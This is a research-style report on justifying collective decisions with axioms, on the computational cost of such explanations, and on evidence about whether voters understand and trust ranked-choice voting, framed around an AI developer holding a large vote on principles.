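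Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, define a justification in two parts. The first is a set of general principles, called axioms, that the audience accepts. The second is a list of particular applications of those axioms that together leave only one possible outcome for these rankings. Four axioms are enough here:

- **Anonymity:** it does not matter who submitted which ranking.
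- **Neutrality:** if the alternatives swap names in every ranking, the winners swap names in the same way.
- **Faithfulness:** if only one person votes, their first choice wins.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups have any winners in common, exactly those alternatives win when the groups vote together.

If only Ann, Ben and Cal vote, all three principles tie. Suppose truthfulness is renamed "privacy", privacy "friendliness" and friendliness "truthfulness". Ann's ranking becomes Ben's, Ben's becomes Cal's and Cal's becomes Ann's, so the group still holds the same three rankings. By anonymity the winners must stay the same, but by neutrality they must be renamed too, and both can be true only if all three principles win. If Dee votes alone, truthfulness wins by faithfulness. Truthfulness is the only winner the two groups share, so by reinforcement it wins when all four vote.

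This argument holds for any voting rule that satisfies the four axioms. Borda and plurality both satisfy them, so both have to elect truthfulness.

Boixel and Endriss also require every application in the list to be necessary, so that the explanation contains no padding. They require at least one voting rule to satisfy all the axioms, because contradictory axioms would let the developer "prove" any outcome.

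### Searching for a justification

A program can find such an argument by looking for a contradiction. It creates one unknown for every way some or all of the people could vote, and the value of each unknown is the set of winners. In the example, each of the four people could abstain or submit one of six rankings, which gives 7^4 − 1 = 2,400 unknowns. Each application of an axiom constrains one or more of them. The program then adds the constraint that truthfulness is not the sole winner under the actual rankings. If no choice of winners satisfies all the constraints, the axioms imply that truthfulness must be the sole winner.

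The full list of constraints is far too long to serve as an explanation, so the program looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. In the example, one such subset has five constraints. One is the added constraint that truthfulness is not the sole winner, and the other four, one application of each axiom, are the explanation.

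*Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) notes that people can often turn a minimal subset of a computer proof's parts into a readable proof when the subset is very small. But minimal subsets can be large. In *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022), a computer proof that certain axioms conflict still had 9,294 parts after a program reduced it to a minimal subset.

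Boixel and Endriss tested their program on all 216 ways in which three people can rank three alternatives, using seven axioms. In 204 of these profiles, one alternative beats every other, and the program could justify it in one step with an axiom that requires it to win. Without that axiom, the program still found a justification for the same winner in 168 profiles. The other 12 of the 216 profiles are cycles like the one formed by Ann, Ben and Cal, where the program could justify a three-way tie but no single winner.

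### From a list to an argument

A list of constraints shows which facts force the outcome, but readers have to work out how they fit together. Boixel, Endriss and de Haan arrange the list as a tree in *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes* (2022). The tree starts by assuming that the outcome is wrong. Each step applies one axiom or splits the argument into cases, and the proof is complete when every branch ends in a contradiction.

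Suppose Ann and Ben prefer truthfulness to privacy, and Cal prefers privacy. The proof assumes that truthfulness does not win outright. By faithfulness, Ann alone would elect truthfulness. The proof then considers two cases for Ben and Cal:

- If truthfulness is their only winner, then by reinforcement it is also the only winner when Ann joins them, which contradicts the assumption.
- If privacy is among their winners, exchanging the two names turns Ben's ranking into Cal's and Cal's into Ben's. Truthfulness must therefore be among the winners too, so the two principles tie. By reinforcement, truthfulness is again the only winner when Ann joins, which contradicts the assumption.

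Boixel and colleagues' program found trees like this one in a few minutes. The developer can set it to find the tree with the fewest steps or to follow some other preference. Boixel and colleagues suspect that people find short trees with few separate cases easiest to follow, but they had not tested this. The size of a tree can grow exponentially with the number of people and alternatives.

### How large a vote the programs can explain

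The 2020 program took 5 to 30 minutes to find all the minimal justifications for one outcome with three people and three alternatives. Most of the difficulty comes from writing out every constraint before the search starts. With ten million people and 200 principles, the number of unknowns would be about 3.7 billion digits long.

The program in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) avoids writing out most of the constraints. It starts with those that concern only the actual rankings. If these are not enough, it adds constraints that link the actual rankings to other possible votes, then those votes to further ones, until it finds a justification or reaches a limit. It also leaves out constraints that follow from others and uses shortcuts for common patterns of argument. For all 762 essentially different ways four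 people can rank four alternatives, these refinements cut the total running time from about 22 hours to less than 40 minutes.

| Alternatives | People | Source of rankings | Profiles explained | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | every distinct profile | 222 of 222 | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 12 | real data | 180 of 180 | 1.2 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | every distinct profile | 509 of 762 | 3 seconds | 17 seconds |
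| 4 | 8 | real data | 161 of 180 | 57 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | random | 167 of 180 | 156 seconds | 9 minutes |

The program explained a larger share of profiles with eight people than with four, possibly because a larger group offers more ways to separate people whose rankings cancel each other. This is encouraging for committees, but a vote on 200 principles is far larger than any case in the table.

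Every outcome the program justified was the Borda outcome, because the experiment's six axioms closely resemble a set that only Borda satisfies. A developer who uses Kemeny or Schulze would need different axioms, and the program might perform much better or worse with those.

### How long an explanation has to be

The simplest explanation of a Borda result is that the winner has the most points. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues object in *Explainable Voting* (2020) that a record of the calculation lets people check it but gives them little reason to think the decision is a good one. They instead explain the result by breaking the vote into simple pieces whose winners are hard to dispute.

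Their method can explain why Borda chose privacy in the earlier five-person example, where three people ranked truthfulness, privacy, friendliness and two ranked privacy, friendliness, truthfulness. Copying every ranking three times should not change the winner. Among the resulting 15 rankings, truthfulness leads privacy by 3 and friendliness by 3, and privacy leads friendliness by 15. The following 25 rankings produce exactly the same leads:

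| Group | Rankings | Winners within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people | five each of truthfulness, privacy, friendliness; privacy, friendliness, truthfulness; and friendliness, truthfulness, privacy | all three tie, by symmetry |
| 8 people | four each of truthfulness, privacy, friendliness; and privacy, truthfulness, friendliness | truthfulness and privacy tie |
| 2 people | one each of privacy, truthfulness, friendliness; and privacy, friendliness, truthfulness | privacy |

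Privacy is the only principle that wins in every group, so by reinforcement it wins among the 25. The last step uses another axiom, cancellation, under which all the alternatives win if the rankings tie on every pair. Adding or removing such rankings therefore cannot change the winner. The set of 25 and the set of 15 have the same leads, so adding and removing rankings that cancel can turn either set into the other, and privacy must win in both.

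Peters and colleagues prove that this method can explain any Borda outcome in a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of alternatives. They also prove that for almost every profile, no explanation using these axioms can be substantially shorter. The explanation has to account for the lead in every pair, and 200 principles form 19,900 pairs. If each pair took one step and each step took ten seconds to read, reading the explanation would take a person 55 hours, as long as judging every pair themselves.

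The number of people affects the length of an explanation much less. The explanation for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, was barely longer than one for eight people and four alternatives. A developer could therefore explain a choice among four final principles to ten million people in a page or two.

Explanations that point to individual rankings lack this advantage. One type lists a set of rankings that would have guaranteed the result however everyone else voted. In a vote between two principles, such a list must include the rankings of more than half of the ten million participants. According to *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024), the shortest such explanations under Borda grow in proportion to the number of people, though they tend to be shorter when the winner's margin is larger.

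It is uncertain whether short proofs from axioms would persuade people. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of Peters and colleagues' *Explainable Voting* (2020) describes a long discussion of how appealing the axioms are and whether the results matter for explaining AI. For example, someone who does not accept the reinforcement axiom has no reason to accept the table above as an argument for privacy.

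### When explaining costs more than counting

Justifying an outcome can take far longer than computing it. Finding the Borda winner from eight rankings of four alternatives takes a few dozen additions, but Nardi and colleagues' program sometimes took minutes to justify the winner.

Boixel and de Haan proved that finding a justification is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly would probably be too slow for some cases. The program has to choose a set of constraints and show that no choice of winners satisfies them all, and the second step can be hard on its own. In the worst case, finding a justification is therefore at least as hard as finding a Kemeny winner.

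This result applies to programs that must work with any list of axioms. The method for Borda finds the right mixture of simple groups by solving equations, so it needs no such search. Solving them takes much more arithmetic than adding up 200 rows of a pairwise matrix, but the work grows only polynomially with the number of principles.

Someone whose favourite principle lost may only want to know why the winner beat it. Under approval voting, the developer can answer by showing them the two principles' approval totals. Under Schulze's rule or ranked pairs, the developer can show them a chain of at most 199 majority victories leading from the winner to their favourite. Neither answer proves that the rule itself is fair.

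### Experiments with explanations

In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) review experiments on whether explanations make people more satisfied with group decisions. In their own study of ranked voting, they paid participants a bonus that depended on which candidate won, to give them a reason to care about the result. They then showed participants explanations built from features related to voting axioms.

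These explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance. The effect was greatest among participants whose least preferred candidate had won, when the explanation compared the winner with their favourite. This suggests that explanations may help most with the people who most dislike an outcome, which is where a developer most needs them. But the participants stood to lose only a small bonus, and people may be harder to satisfy if an AI system they use every day ignores a principle they care about.

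The review describes similar results for other kinds of decision:

- **Sharing a payoff:** Nizri and colleagues explained how a group's joint earnings should be divided by breaking the problem into smaller ones. Participants found the division fair after reading the explanations.
- **Dividing rent:** Lee and colleagues showed people how a program had assigned rooms and rent. Participants who saw only their own result thought it unfair, while those who also saw everyone else's preferences and results thought it fair.
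- **Sharing photos and other content online:** Mosca and Such found that people preferred explanations that compared the recommendation with what they had wanted, if the two differed.

The rent experiment is hard to copy in a large vote. Flatmates can see one another's preferences, but ten million voters can see only totals, and publishing everyone's rankings would expose their opinions.

Suryanarayana and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size, so a developer cannot estimate from the review how many more people would accept a result. Satisfaction is also a poor test of an explanation's quality, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong result might raise satisfaction just as much.

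A developer could test whether explanations help people recognise errors or only persuade them. One group would receive no explanation, a second would receive a correct explanation of a correct result, and a third would receive a persuasive explanation of a result that the researchers had secretly altered. With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent. If acceptance rose equally in the second and third groups, the explanations would only be persuading people. The researchers would have to tell participants about the alteration afterwards.

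### Choosing axioms to suit an outcome

A developer who can choose the axioms after seeing the votes may be able to choose the winner. In the five-person example, the axioms behind Borda justify privacy as the winner, but the axiom that any alternative that beats every other must win justifies truthfulness in one step. A list of seven axioms gives the developer 127 combinations to try.

Boixel and Endriss consider it a strength that different axioms can support different outcomes, since a group can use the competing arguments in its discussions. They also prove that the same set of axioms can never justify two outcomes for the same rankings. At least one voting rule must satisfy the whole set, and that rule gives only one outcome, so the set cannot justify both privacy and truthfulness. A developer who commits to a set of axioms before the vote therefore cannot use those axioms to defend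 whichever outcome it likes.

There may also be little room to steer the outcome when very few people vote. In the 204 three-person profiles where one alternative beat every other, Boixel and Endriss's program could not justify a different outcome with any combination of its seven axioms. The five-person example shows that conflicts can appear in slightly larger groups.

A single set of axioms may be too weak to settle every vote. Boixel and Endriss therefore suggest that a group could rank its axioms in advance and adopt the outcome that the most convincing set justifies. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out that procedures like this can produce decisions that violate the axioms people used to make them.

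For example, suppose the developer elects the alternative that beats every other by majority, if one exists, and otherwise relies on the Borda axioms, including reinforcement. Five people vote. Two rank truthfulness first, privacy second and friendliness third; two rank privacy first, friendliness second and truthfulness third; and one ranks friendliness first, truthfulness second and privacy third. Their majorities form a cycle, so the developer uses the Borda axioms and privacy wins. In a separate group of two, one person ranks truthfulness first, privacy second and friendliness third, and the other ranks privacy first, truthfulness second and friendliness third, so truthfulness and privacy tie.

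Reinforcement requires privacy to win when all seven vote together. But truthfulness beats each rival by four votes to three, so the developer's procedure elects it instead. The developer has defended privacy in the group of five by using reinforcement, which its own procedure violates when the two groups merge.

The developer can avoid this inconsistency by applying a single rule to every vote and using only axioms that the rule satisfies. It still has to choose between the Borda axioms and respect for majorities, since no rule satisfies both in every case. It could ask participants which they prefer. Judging seven axioms would take them much less time than judging 200 principles, but the developer would need a rule for combining their answers too.

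### Fluent explanations that are wrong

A language model can explain a result in plain words without having followed the calculation. In the five-person example, it might write that privacy won because most people preferred it to truthfulness, when only 40 per cent did. A reader without the pairwise matrix could easily believe this explanation, and the model could defend truthfulness just as fluently if the developer announced that truthfulness had won.

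The developer can reduce this risk by having a solver find the proof first and using the language model only to reword it. A simple program can check each application of an axiom before the model sees it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combines solvers with language models to explain the results of optimisation programs. The model could still add a false reason or leave out a necessary step, so the developer should publish the formal proof alongside the text. Fixed templates, such as "If only Dee votes, truthfulness wins", avoid rewording errors but make long explanations tedious.

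A justification can be correct without describing how the developer reached its decision. Abramowitz and Mattei distinguish between requirements on an outcome and requirements on the rule that produced it. For example, a developer could choose privacy for commercial reasons and then truthfully point out that no other principle is better for everyone. This doesn't show people that their votes had any influence. To rule this out, outsiders need to repeat the count or check a certificate, as well as read the justification.

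A justification also takes the rankings as given. Peters and colleagues discuss virtual democracy, in which a system predicts how people would vote and applies a voting rule, usually Borda, to the predictions. They note that a full explanation has to cover both the individual predictions and how the system combines them. An axiomatic proof could correctly show that privacy wins under the predicted rankings even if many of the people concerned would reject the rankings attributed to them. The proof also can't explain why a language model drafted some principles and not others.

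Personal explanations would be especially hard to check. Even if reviewers found no errors in a random sample of 300, nearly 100,000 of the ten million explanations could still be wrong.

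## Whether people understand voting rules and whether that affects trust

Most voters can fill in a ranked ballot, but there is little evidence that understanding the count makes them trust the result. The research comes mainly from American elections that use instant-runoff voting, known there as ranked choice voting. It suggests that who won, what political parties say and how familiar the rule is may affect trust at least as much as understanding does.

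People can know how to fill in a ballot without knowing how the votes produce a result. In the earlier five-person example, the same rankings elect privacy under Borda and truthfulness under Kemeny, and someone who finds the ranking easy may not know which rule will be used. Even someone who understands both rules may think one of them, or its result, unfair.

### What voters say about the ballot

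*Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting* (Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey, 2019) reports a telephone survey of 2,189 people just after they voted in November 2014. Of these, 1,220 lived in four Californian cities with ranked choice voting and 969 in similar cities with plurality voting.

| | Plurality cities | Ranked choice cities |
|---|---|---|
| Found the voting instructions "very easy" | 73% | 61% |
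| Found them "very" or "somewhat" easy | 93% | 88% |
| Said they understood their local voting system "very" or "extremely" well | 63% | 54% |
| Said they understood it "not at all well" | 14% | 13% |

The gap in the first row remained after the researchers controlled for race, age, gender, education and interest in the election. People in the two groups of cities claimed to understand other voting systems about equally well, so those in ranked choice cities were probably not just less confident in general. The last row is harder to interpret because many people who know that the candidate with the most votes wins may never have heard the word "plurality".

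Age made a large difference. In the researchers' model, a 75-year-old has a 57 per cent chance of calling the instructions very easy in a ranked choice city and an 81 per cent chance in a plurality city. Race made no difference in the ranked choice cities, where the estimate is 60 or 61 per cent for white, Black, Latino and Asian voters. In the plurality cities, it is 79 per cent for white voters and 60 to 69 per cent for the others. The racial gap is absent under ranked choice voting mainly because white voters found those instructions harder.

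Surveys in single cities give similar or higher figures. *The Voting Experience*, a review by the American think tank New America, reports that 86 per cent of polling-place voters in San Francisco's first ranked choice election in 2004 said they understood the system fairly or perfectly well, as did 90 per cent in Minneapolis in 2009. Local election officials tend to believe that many voters do not understand the rules. The two accounts may be compatible, since people can overrate their own understanding and officials mostly hear from voters who need help.

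### What voters do with the ballot

Ballots are better evidence of understanding than self-reports, and the two sometimes conflict. New America describes a survey by Joseph Coll of likely voters in the 2020 Democratic primaries, in which older people reported more difficulty with ranking but were more likely to complete their ballots correctly.

A mistake on a ranked ballot also does not necessarily void it. In simulated elections in 2020, Jason Maloy found that people broke at least one instruction more often on ranked ballots than on single-choice ones, but ranked ballots were no more likely to be void. Cheryl Boudreau, Jonathan Colner and Scott MacKenzie ran a survey experiment based on San Francisco's 2020 elections. Among people with little political knowledge and no voter guide, 70 per cent marked at least one candidate on a ranked ballot, compared with 45 per cent on a single-choice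 ballot.

The most serious common error is an overvote, where someone gives two or more candidates the same rank. *More Choices, More Problems* (Cormack, 2023) found that in New York City's 2021 party primaries, the city's first to use ranked choice voting, overvotes voided more ballots in districts with lower incomes and less education. A follow-up, *More Chances, Fewer Problems* (2026), found that far fewer ballots were void in the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary than in 2021, and that the link with lower education had weakened but not disappeared.

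These patterns concern districts, so they do not prove that the people who made the errors had less education. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* raises another objection to Cormack's first paper, arguing that any extra errors should be weighed against the votes that ranking saves. It cites an estimate that ranked choice voting lets 17 per cent more votes affect the contest between the leading candidates. That may be a good reason to accept some errors, but it does little to help voters in districts where the errors are concentrated.

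Alaska's change of voting rule allows a before-and-after comparison. Anthony, Manion and colleagues calculated the share of ballots without a valid vote in each contest for *The Information Landscape and Voters' Understanding of RCV in Alaska* (2023), a conference draft of a study they published in 2025.

| General election | 2014–2020, single choice | 2022, ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| US House | 2.4% | 1.3% |
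| State house | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| State senate | 7.2% | 7.9% |

After adjustment for the number of candidates and other factors, the only significant change was a rise of 1.7 percentage points in state senate contests. The share fell much more in primaries, from 7 to 0.8 per cent for the US House. But Alaskans choose only one candidate in the primary, so ranking cannot explain that improvement. When the state introduced ranking, it also opened its primaries to all parties, which gave many voters more candidates to choose from.

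A vote on 200 principles would be much harder to complete than any of these elections. In Boudreau's experiment, the share of less informed people who used their rankings fell substantially when the number of candidates rose from three to seven. An online form could prevent overvotes by rejecting two principles in the same place, but it could not detect that someone had misread the instructions and put their favourite last, because that ranking is valid.

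### Testing whether people can follow the count

A short test can show whether a person knows how the count works, which a valid ballot or a claim to understand the system cannot. The test could ask which value wins under ranked choice voting if 40 people rank truthfulness first, 35 rank privacy first, and 25 rank friendliness first and privacy second. Friendliness is eliminated, its votes go to privacy, and privacy wins by 60 to 40. Someone who answers "truthfulness" has probably applied plurality instead. One such question is not enough, because a third of people who guess at random would get it right, but fewer than one in 25 would get three different questions right.

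Practice seems to help more than reading. New America reports that Melody Crowder-Meyer, Shana Kushner Gadarian and Jessica Trounstine found that brief practice with ranked choice voting made people significantly more likely to understand how it works. David Kimball and Joseph Anthony found that a longer written description did not change how easy people thought the rule was. More than 70 per cent of their participants rated ranked choice and single-choice voting as equally easy, though single-choice voting had the higher average rating.

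A developer could therefore let participants rank four principles and watch the count before they rank the full list. This would work well for instant-runoff voting, where people can follow each elimination. For a Kemeny count of 200 principles, participants could learn from the example what the rule minimises, but not how a solver finds the answer.

### Whether understanding leads to support

Understanding a voting rule is not enough to make people want to keep it, since many who find a rule easy do not. In exit polls listed by FairVote (2025), 95 per cent of New York voters in 2021 found their ballot simple to complete and 77 per cent supported using ranked choice voting again, so at least 18 per cent found the ballot simple without supporting the rule's further use. In Minneapolis the same year, the figures were 88 and 76 per cent, so the same was true of at least 12 per cent.

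Experiments can test the causal claim more directly. In *Support for Ranked Choice Voting and Partisanship of Voters* (2021), Anthony, Kimball and colleagues asked a large national sample to choose among possible presidential candidates, first with a single vote and then by ranking them. Some participants read one sentence about each rule, while others read a fuller account that explained how votes transfer.

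The fuller account did not increase support for ranked choice voting, and a large majority in each of four racial groups preferred the single vote. A message that ranked choice voting helps elect more women and people of color did increase support among Latino, Black and Asian American participants. A message that the rule confuses some voters reduced support only slightly.

This suggests that people care more about what a rule does for them than about how it works. But the experiment is a limited test, because a few sentences may not have improved anyone's understanding. It also measured support for a rule, and someone can prefer the old rule and still trust results under the new one.

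*Voter Satisfaction with Ranked Choice Voting* (Barkley, 2025) reports an experiment at Duke University that randomly assigned 923 people to one of six mock ballots listing five candidates from the 2024 election. One ballot was single-choice, and the other five were ranked ballots with different layouts or instructions. Almost 80 per cent of participants found their ballot somewhat or extremely easy. Four of the five ranked ballots seemed less easy than the single-choice ballot, but only the ranked ballot with poor instructions seemed more confusing or made people less confident that their vote would count correctly.

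Participants who ranked the candidates were slightly less satisfied with the voting method than those who made a single choice, but they were more satisfied with the outcome and more likely to think it fair, whatever their own preferences. The simpler ballot therefore did not produce more trust in the result. Barkley recruited the participants online with a gift-card lottery, so they may have been more comfortable with unfamiliar forms than the general public. The election was also a mock one, so they had nothing at stake.

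In this experiment, clear instructions for filling in the ballot matter, but none of its measures shows whether participants could have worked out the winner.

### Winning, familiarity and party

The way a candidate wins can affect trust even when voters understand the rule. Under ranked choice voting, a candidate who trails on first choices can still win, as Hutchinson did in Oakland. In *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, Cerrone and McClintock (2023) report a survey experiment in which such victories significantly reduced American voters' satisfaction. This is a problem for the argument that a better rule earns trust, because these are the cases where ranked choice voting changes the result.

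Rules that respect majorities have the same problem. A developer could announce that privacy beats every other principle in one-on-one comparisons, and supporters of truthfulness could reply that more people ranked truthfulness first.

Familiarity with a voting rule probably helps. In San Francisco, Black and Latino voters were less likely than others to say they understood the new system in 2004, but researchers found no such gap in 2005. Barkley's participants from states where ranked choice voting is widespread trusted it more. This may be partly because states are more likely to adopt and keep a system their voters already like. The fall in New York's void ballots is better evidence of learning, though voters can learn to avoid errors without coming to trust the count.

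*Support for Ranked Choice Voting across Race and Partisanship*, a short report on the national experiment, found that Democrats rated ranked choice voting more favourably than Republicans did, especially among white participants. In Barkley's experiment, more conservative participants were less likely to think the ranked choice outcome was fair, except with one type of ballot.

It is hard to tell whether people follow their party's message or have reached the same view themselves. In Alaska, both major parties opposed ranked choice voting before voters narrowly adopted it in 2020. By the 2022 elections, Republican candidates were urging supporters to "rank the red", while Sarah Palin, who had lost a ranked choice election that August, said the system had disenfranchised voters. Her complaint fits the view that losers blame the rules, but Republican governor Mike Dunleavy, who won under both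 the old system and the new one, still objects that ranked choice voting makes outcomes less transparent, as quoted in Must Read Alaska's *Lieutenant Governor Approves Petition to Repeal Ranked-Choice Voting*.

No experiment described here varied understanding, the winner, familiarity and party messages together, so their effects can't be compared on a common scale. The safest conclusion is that explaining how votes are counted has little effect on support by itself, while several influences unrelated to comprehension are associated with real differences in trust.

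### Alaska votes again

Alaskans have twice voted against repealing their system, which combines ranked choice general elections with open primaries. In 2024 the repeal failed by 743 votes out of about 321,000 (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). On 3 November 2026 it failed by a much wider margin, with 53.5 per cent against and a lead of 18,655 votes in unofficial results from 13 November (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026).

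The lead grew from 0.2 to 7 percentage points in two years, as one would expect if people come to accept a rule as they use it. But the vote is not a clean test of this, because the measure would also have ended open primaries and repealed campaign disclosure rules, and some people may have voted against it to keep those. Opponents of repeal had also raised more money, $10.4 million by late October compared with nearly $2.6 million for its supporters, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026).

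Supporters of repeal called the system confusing and easy to manipulate. They cited, for example, a little-known candidate named Dan Sullivan, who reached the general election alongside the incumbent senator of the same name because four candidates advance from the primary. Sharing a name would confuse voters under any rule.

Results elsewhere were mixed. *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026* (Mantell, 2026), a FairVote press release, reports that Longmont, Colorado, adopted ranked choice voting and that a measure in Irvine, California, was leading two days after the election. *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California* (Winger, 2026) reports that Honolulu rejected ranked choice voting. These results show that many voters will choose a more complicated rule, but they don't show whether those voters understand it.

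### An easy ballot with a complicated count

Ranked choice voting makes both the ballot and the count more complicated than plurality does, so studies of it cannot easily show which of the two bothers people. The method of equal shares can keep the ballot simple while complicating the count. It is a proportional rule for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Residents can just approve the projects they like, but the count is harder to do by hand than adding up approvals.

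Suppose ten residents vote on how their city should spend €1,000. Six approve a cycle path for €240, a library for €300 and a sports hall for €360. The other four approve only a playground for €400. If the city funds the projects with the most approvals, it spends €900 on the first three and has too little left for the playground.

Equal shares instead gives each resident €100. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it, and one version of the rule starts with the project that costs each supporter least. Six residents pay €40 each for the cycle path and €50 each for the library, which leaves them €10 each, too little for the sports hall. The four other residents pay €100 each for the playground.

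When thousands of residents approve overlapping sets of projects, some of a project's supporters run out of money before others, and the rest must pay more. Each purchase changes what everyone can afford next, so a resident could hardly repeat the whole count on paper. They could still understand that everyone controls an equal part of the budget, and the city could show them which projects their own €100 paid for.

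Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland have used the method, so some local governments are willing to adopt a count that most residents could not reproduce. This is weaker evidence that residents trust the count, because they may accept the result because they like the projects, trust the council or have paid little attention to the rule.

### Accepting a rule on someone else's word

Australia's long use of transferable votes suggests that people will accept a count they cannot repeat if an institution they trust vouches for it. The American evidence partly supports this argument. Explanations change little and attitudes differ a great deal between parties, which suggests that people do not rely mainly on understanding. But this evidence does not show that an institution's endorsement can replace understanding.

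When people rely on an institution to apply a voting rule, its mistakes can also discredit the rule. In 2021, New York's Board of Elections accidentally included 135,000 test ballots in its first ranked choice results, according to IVN (2025), an outlet that favours electoral reform. The Christian Science Monitor's *A bipartisan election fix* reports that experts blamed the board more than the voting rule, but the newspaper warned that the damage to ranked choice voting could be severe. The favourable exit polls could not measure this damage because pollsters questioned people as they voted, before the results were released.

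Test ballots could also be counted by mistake in a plurality election. But a voter who understands plurality may see at once that the error is in the totals, not the rule. Under a less familiar rule, people may find it harder to tell a mistake from a surprising but correct result. This is a better argument for simple rules than the claim that they earn trust at every election. Simplicity may matter most when people have just lost confidence in the institution that vouches for the rule.

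An AI developer can vouch for the result less credibly than an election board can, because the developer has an interest in it. The developer may also have a language model draft the principles. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, but people can like a text without accepting that the system that wrote it should help decide how other AI systems behave.

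Researchers could test what people would accept by showing everyone the same 75 adopted principles and varying how the developer says it chose them, whether by counting approvals, by equal shares, or with a language model's predictions. They could also vary whether the developer alone or an independent body vouches for the result. A short test would record who understood the procedure, and the researchers would compare people whose favourite principle was adopted with those whose favourite was not. If the independent body raised acceptance in the second group more than the simpler count did, a developer could justify using the more complicated rule. Those people would have to trust the body, however, and in a country divided along party lines there may be no single body they all trust.
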